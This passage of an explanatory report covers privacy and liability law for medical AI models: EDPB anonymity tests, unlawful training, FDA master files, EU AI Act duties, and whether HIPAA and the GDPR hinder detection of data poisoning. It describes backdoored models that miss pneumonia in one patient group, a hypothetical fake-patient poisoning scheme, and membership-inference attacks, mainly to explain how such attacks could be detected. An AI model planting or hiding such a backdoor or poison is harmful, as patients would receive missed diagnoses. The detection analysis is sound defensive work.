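The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must pass both parts of a test:

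1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

The test covers all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A model that would fail if anyone could download it may therefore pass if only a hospital's staff can query it.

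Under the Opinion, regulators should look at how a developer chose the training data, what it did to limit identification and how the model performed against attacks. The attacks to test include membership inference, model inversion and the repetition of training data. A developer that hasn't documented such tests will struggle to show that its model is anonymous.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. A developer who reported only the average from an audit like Knolle and colleagues' would miss the few highly exposed patients whose risk determines whether the model meets this standard. The language model that revealed HIV diagnoses from appointment details would clearly fail it.

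The pneumonia system is harder to classify. Nobody has reconstructed recognisable medical scans from a linear classifier on a public encoder, which supports classifying the system as anonymous. But attacks that infer whether a person's data was used in training have had some success against such classifiers, and that fact alone can be health information. The hospital would need test results for its own model, and the classification could change as attacks improve.

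### Adapting a model that someone trained unlawfully

If the university had no legal basis for training its encoder on patients' scans, the result for whoever uses the model next depends on which of the three situations in the Opinion applies.

| Situation | Consequence under the Opinion |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the university uses it | The original breach may make the later use unlawful, depending on the facts |
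| The model still contains personal data, and the hospital uses it | The hospital must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully; regulators consider that check when they judge the hospital's use |
| The university made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the original breach doesn't affect later use |

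In the second situation, the hospital should at least ask where the scans came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The greater the risk to patients, the more thorough the check should be. Linear probing wouldn't move the hospital into the third situation, because it leaves the encoder and anything memorised in it unchanged.

In the third situation, the hospital still needs a legal basis under privacy law to process its own 4,000 training scans and every new patient's scan.

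Regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, if milder measures are not enough, the model itself. A hospital could then lose an effective tool because of a legal violation it had no part in. This is another reason to keep a fallback built on an unrelated encoder.

Importantly for medicine, the Opinion doesn't analyse the GDPR's special rules on health data, which generally prohibit processing such data unless an exception applies. The Opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, so a court could take a different view of when a model is anonymous.

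### Who answers for a flawed base model

Device law in both jurisdictions holds the company that sells the finished device mainly responsible. The FDA restated this on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt).

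But the manufacturer may know little about the base model. The FDA therefore asked for comments on voluntary "master files", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information such as the origin of the training data, known failures and plans for updates. Manufacturers could refer to this file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Hall Render stresses that a file wouldn't mean the FDA had approved the base model, and manufacturers would remain responsible for their devices. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA states on its page about the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance.

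A master file could show that a developer had been careless about its data, but it might not reveal a backdoor that an employee planted without the developer's knowledge.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required many developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect those models against cyberattacks. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models are among the most powerful. A chest X-ray encoder is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose.

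The Act will also require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement. Suppliers who publish components under a free open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the university posts its encoder that way, the device manufacturer must still meet Article 15, but this provision gives it no right to information or help from the university.

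The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective device and, in some cases, from the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a patient harmed by the university's encoder would usually have to claim against the company that built it into a product.

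#### When the hospital is the developer

A hospital that buys a device has fewer duties than the manufacturer, but it must protect patient data. From August 2028, hospitals in the EU must also follow the device's instructions and monitor the system. A hospital's legal position changes if it builds the tool itself, as in the pneumonia example, with no manufacturer between it and the university.

The Medical Device Regulation lets EU hospitals make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but those devices must still meet its basic safety requirements. It is less clear whether Article 15 of the AI Act applies to them, because the Act's high-risk category depends on assessment by an outside body, which in-house devices generally don't need.

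US policy on in-house models is also unsettled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Such a framework would need to cover downloaded base models, since few hospitals train their own.

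Putting most of the responsibility on the manufacturer makes sense because the manufacturer chooses the base model, can refuse one with poor records, and is best placed to test the finished product. But it cannot detect a backdoor that current scanners miss, whatever the contract or liability rule. Hospitals can still negotiate for the base model's name, notice of updates and help after an incident, all of which would have shortened the three-week wait in the recall exercise.

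### Does privacy law hide poisoning?

Abtahi argues that HIPAA and the GDPR protect patients but may also restrict the comparisons between patients and institutions that would reveal data poisoning. The most elaborate example is a hypothetical attack in which a group sends fake patients to clinics with scripted histories. AI note-taking software records the visits, and the false records are later used to train other models. Abtahi estimates that the attack would cost between $50,000 and $200,000 and might never be detected, but gives the scenario a low confidence rating and notes that it has no precedent.

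HIPAA lets a hospital use its patients' records for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, without asking each patient. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires the hospital to review activity in its information systems. A single hospital can therefore compare a model's errors across its patient groups or look for suspiciously similar notes.

Comparisons between hospitals are harder, but HIPAA allows several ways to make them. A vendor that handles data for several hospitals can combine their records to analyse their quality of care, if its contracts allow this. Hospitals can share records under a data-use agreement if they remove names and other direct identifiers. They can also report safety problems with a device to its manufacturer.

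Many checks don't require sharing records. Suppose a backdoor makes a model miss pneumonia in one small patient group, and 20 hospitals each treat two such patients. A model with a normal 9% miss rate would miss both patients at a given hospital 0.8% of the time. Staff who check many groups could easily dismiss that result as bad luck. If the hospitals add up their counts, they find 40 misses in 40 cases. To do this, they only need to agree on how to define the group and which model version to count.

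The GDPR gives Abtahi's argument more support. It recognises network and information security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but processing health data also requires one of the special exceptions. One such exception covers the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, and it relies on EU or national law for the details and safeguards. A check that is routine in one country may therefore need new legal work in another, which could delay a cross-border investigation.

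The July 2026 amendments may help a little because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. In Abtahi's opening scenario, a poisoned radiology model misses cancers mainly in particular demographic groups, so a bias check might find the pattern even if nobody suspected an attack. The check would be less useful against a trigger that affects patients at random.

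Abtahi's estimate of a 6-to-12-month delay doesn't separate the effect of privacy law from other causes, such as rare triggers, slow diagnoses and poor records. Privacy law probably slows some investigations, particularly when a hospital's lawyers are unsure which exception applies. Hospitals that share a vendor could settle that question before an incident by agreeing on which counts to exchange and who may examine individual records if the counts look wrong.
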